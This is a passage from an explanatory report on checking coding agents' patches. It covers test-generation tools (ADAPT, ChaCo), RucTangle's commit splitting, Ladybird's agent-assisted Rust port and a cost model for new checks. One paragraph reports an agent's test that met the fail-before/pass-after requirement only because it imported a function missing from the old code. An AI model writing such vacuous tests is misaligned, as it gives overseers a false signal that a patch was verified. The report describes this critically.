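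ChaCo assumes that the patch is correct, so its tests can treat a bug as correct behavior. Even so, one of them helped reveal a bug in a SciPy signal-processing function. The test covered a previously untested branch and passed on the researchers' machine, but it failed when SciPy's own system ran it with other array libraries. The developers then fixed the function.

*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) sets a stricter requirement. Its agent must write a test that fails on the code before the patch and passes on the code after it. A tool runs each candidate test on both versions and reports the results, so the agent can revise a test that passes on both. Once a test meets the requirement, the tool also lists any changed lines the test doesn't reach.

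The agent produced at least one such test for 62.0% of 426 fixes from SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o, and for 89.9% with GPT-5 mini. BLAST, an earlier tool, did so for 35.4% with GPT-4o. Haratian and colleagues also compared their tool, ADAPT, with ChaCo on 137 pull requests, using GPT-5 mini for both. ADAPT reached its goal of full coverage on 83.9% of them at $0.145 each, and ChaCo on 79.6% at an estimated $0.44 each. The newer model seems to have affected ChaCo's results more than the difference between the tools did.

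A test that fails before a patch and passes after it shows that the patch changed something, but not that the change was right. All the patches in this experiment were the developers' own fixes. If the agent had patched the billing function with Python's built-in rounding, ADAPT could have written such a test for the $19.99 item, whose tax goes from $1.49 to $1.50. It could not have written one for the $3.00 item, because the tax on it is the same before and after the patch.

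Some tests also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, which still meets the requirement. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes an agent's test file that imported a function the old code didn't have. The file failed to load on the old version, so it would have counted as failing whatever its tests checked.

Tests like these protect well against later changes that undo the patch, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to accept it. Characterization tests are better for that decision because the agent records the old behaviour before writing the patch, so it can't copy the patch's mistakes into them.

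### Splitting a patch so that each part runs

Splitting a patch lowers its total risk only if somebody learns something between the parts, which requires the program to run after each one. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, which divides a finished patch into an ordered series of commits. An agent groups the changes by purpose. The tool then applies the commits one at a time and checks after each whether the project's tests can load. If they can't, it reorders the commits, has the agent regroup them, or merges neighbouring ones.

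RucTangle split 131 patches by Claude Opus 4.6 into series of commits, with a median of eight commits per patch. Every version in every series was runnable, meaning that its tests loaded, even if some failed. Four other methods left at least one unrunnable version in 21% to 37% of their series. With RucTangle, an average of 1.7% of the tests that passed at the end had broken along the way, compared with 16% to 32% for the other methods.

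A fault is easier to find when a patch is split into a series of commits and the code runs after each one. If a test passes before the patch and fails after it, a program can test the version halfway through, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. With eight commits, that takes about three runs. For patches that had broken existing tests, the researchers gave repair agents the series and the suspected commit. A repair counted as successful if it fixed those tests without breaking others.

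| Repair model | Patches | Repaired without the split | Repaired with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 453 | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 453 | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 150 | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 150 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 150 | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 150 | 50.0% | 48.7% |

All six models fixed the broken tests more often with the split, but five also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed all the target tests in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but broke other tests in 43.3%, up from 34.0%. A generated description could also mislead a repair agent. One commit had wrongly deleted some line breaks, and its message described them as redundant. An agent found the deletion but kept doubting the correct repair until it ran out of steps.

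The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of smaller commits from that of naming a suspect. Either way, the search needs a failing test. For the billing module, RucTangle could make a 400-line patch easier to read, but it couldn't locate a wrong tie rule that no test exposes.

### Large rewrites with something to match

A very large change can be safe to attempt when its output can be checked against that of an existing program. In February 2026, Andreas Kling of the web browser project Ladybird described porting parts of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. These parts read JavaScript and translate it into bytecode, the simpler instructions that the engine runs. Using Claude Code and Codex, Kling produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks.

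Kling required the new code to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old. The new code did no worse on any of the 52,898 tests in test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, or on any of the project's 12,461 regression tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output.

This is a very large characterization test, and it has the same weakness. If the C++ version translated some unusual JavaScript wrongly, the Rust version had to do so too. The comparison also doesn't measure how easy the code is to maintain, and Kling acknowledged that the Rust code was made to imitate the C++ so that the outputs would match. Kling chose what to port and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so the port was not one enormous unattended patch.

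A rebuild from a written specification has no old output to compare against, so checking it depends entirely on tests derived from the specification. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which covers agents' rebuilds of whole apps, therefore adds a mutation check, but that check can't show whether the specification itself is right.

### When a new check is worth its cost

The expected-loss rule from the earlier section gives a rough price for a check. If no check exists yet, a new one that catches a share *d* of the defects in *n* changed lines saves

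*n* × *p* × *d* × *h*,

where *p* is again the chance of a defect per line and *h* is the loss from each one that escapes. With *p* at 0.002, *h* at $10,000 and *d* at 0.6, a check on the 400-line tax feature is worth up to $4,800. For the one-line fix it is worth $12, so few companies would build it for that alone. But a good test also protects later patches. If agents will change 400 lines of the module over the next year, ten at a time, the same test is worth $4,800 in total, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

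The calculation fails if *d* is close to zero, and the most common reason is that nobody knows the right answer. Recorded orders can help check a restructuring, which should leave every amount unchanged, but they can't be used to check the new tax rates for 30 regions, because the old program never charged them. The company would need worked examples from the tax authorities or an accountant before any test could be much use.

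An agent that misunderstands the tax rules can also write that mistake into its tests, and if asked for ten more tests, it will repeat the mistake in those too. A second agent that reads the rules without seeing the patch is more likely to notice the mistake, unless the rules are unclear.

Finally, setting up the environment for a check may take more work than the check can save. Dipongkor and colleagues found that some projects are hard to build at all. A billing system may depend on a bank's servers, which the company can't use for experiments, and a mock of the bank is a weak substitute. If the bank offers no test account, the company can still check the tax calculation separately, keep the edits to the payment code small, and have a person watch the first real payments.
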